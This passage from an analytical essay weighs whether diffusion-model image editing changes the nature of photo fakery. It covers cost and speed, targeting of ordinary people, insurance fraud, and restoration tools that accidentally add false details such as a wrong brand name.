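Speed improvements are harder to separate in this way, because waiting one second instead of 20 helps both an honest user and a person making thousands of abusive pictures. If a company pays for the processor, faster editing also makes a free service cheaper to offer, and free services attract people who would never have installed software.

### Does cheap editing change the nature of the practice?

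One view is that diffusion editing has only made an old practice cheaper. Roca and colleagues note that image manipulation is older than digital photography. A skilled retoucher can add a dent to a car door by hand, control every pixel and leave the rest of the photograph untouched. A fraud ring or a government could always pay for this skill, so AI may add little to what they can do. Many deceptions need no editing. For example, a genuine photograph of a flood can mislead people if the caption names the wrong town. If faces generated by GANs still fool most people, restricting diffusion models would leave much of the problem in place.

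This argument works well for forgers who have money and a valuable target, but badly for a pupil who wants to humiliate a classmate. The classmate's main protection used to be that hardly anyone at school could make a convincing fake, and nobody would have hired a professional to do it. That protection disappears when a fake requires only one photograph and one sentence, and people whom forgers would previously have ignored become possible targets.

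Speed can also improve the quality of the fake. Suppose a manual edit takes three hours and an AI edit takes ten seconds. In the time it takes to make one manual edit, a person could make 1,080 AI edits and keep only the most convincing. Pavão's participants saw pictures that had been through this kind of selection.

A fake made by editing a genuine photograph with a diffusion model is easier to believe than a wholly generated picture, because most of what a suspicious viewer checks will be real. Wholly generated pictures are also easy to make, but they may show a street that doesn't exist. Manual edits have always had the advantage of starting from a real photograph, but few people could make them.

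The disagreement is largely about what used to stop people from making fake images. If effort stopped them, a tool that removes the effort adds a lot of harm. If they were stopped by fear of being caught, or by the difficulty of getting others to believe the picture, easier editing changes less. For sexual images of ordinary people, effort seems to have mattered a lot. Grok's output of images of all kinds rose about fourteenfold when its owner drew attention to its editing feature, although publicity and novelty caused some of that rise. Someone who joined in because it took only one public reply would probably not have spent an evening learning manual editing software.

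There is too little evidence to say whether diffusion models pose a greater risk of insurance fraud than other image tools. Claimants have an obvious financial motive, but they can also exaggerate a real dent, reuse an old photograph or damage the car themselves. An insurer could learn more by comparing claims from before and after easy editing tools became common, as long as it checked a random sample of cars in both periods.

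Accidental falsification is the clearest difference in kind from earlier image tools. A retoucher who paints a brand name onto a guitar knows they are painting letters, but the police employee in Auckland only wanted a sharper picture, and the software added the wrong brand. Manual sharpening can exaggerate edges and noise, but it doesn't normally produce a legible word that was never there. Part of the added risk from restoration tools therefore comes from people who don't mean to deceive anyone and so have no reason to check what the software has added.
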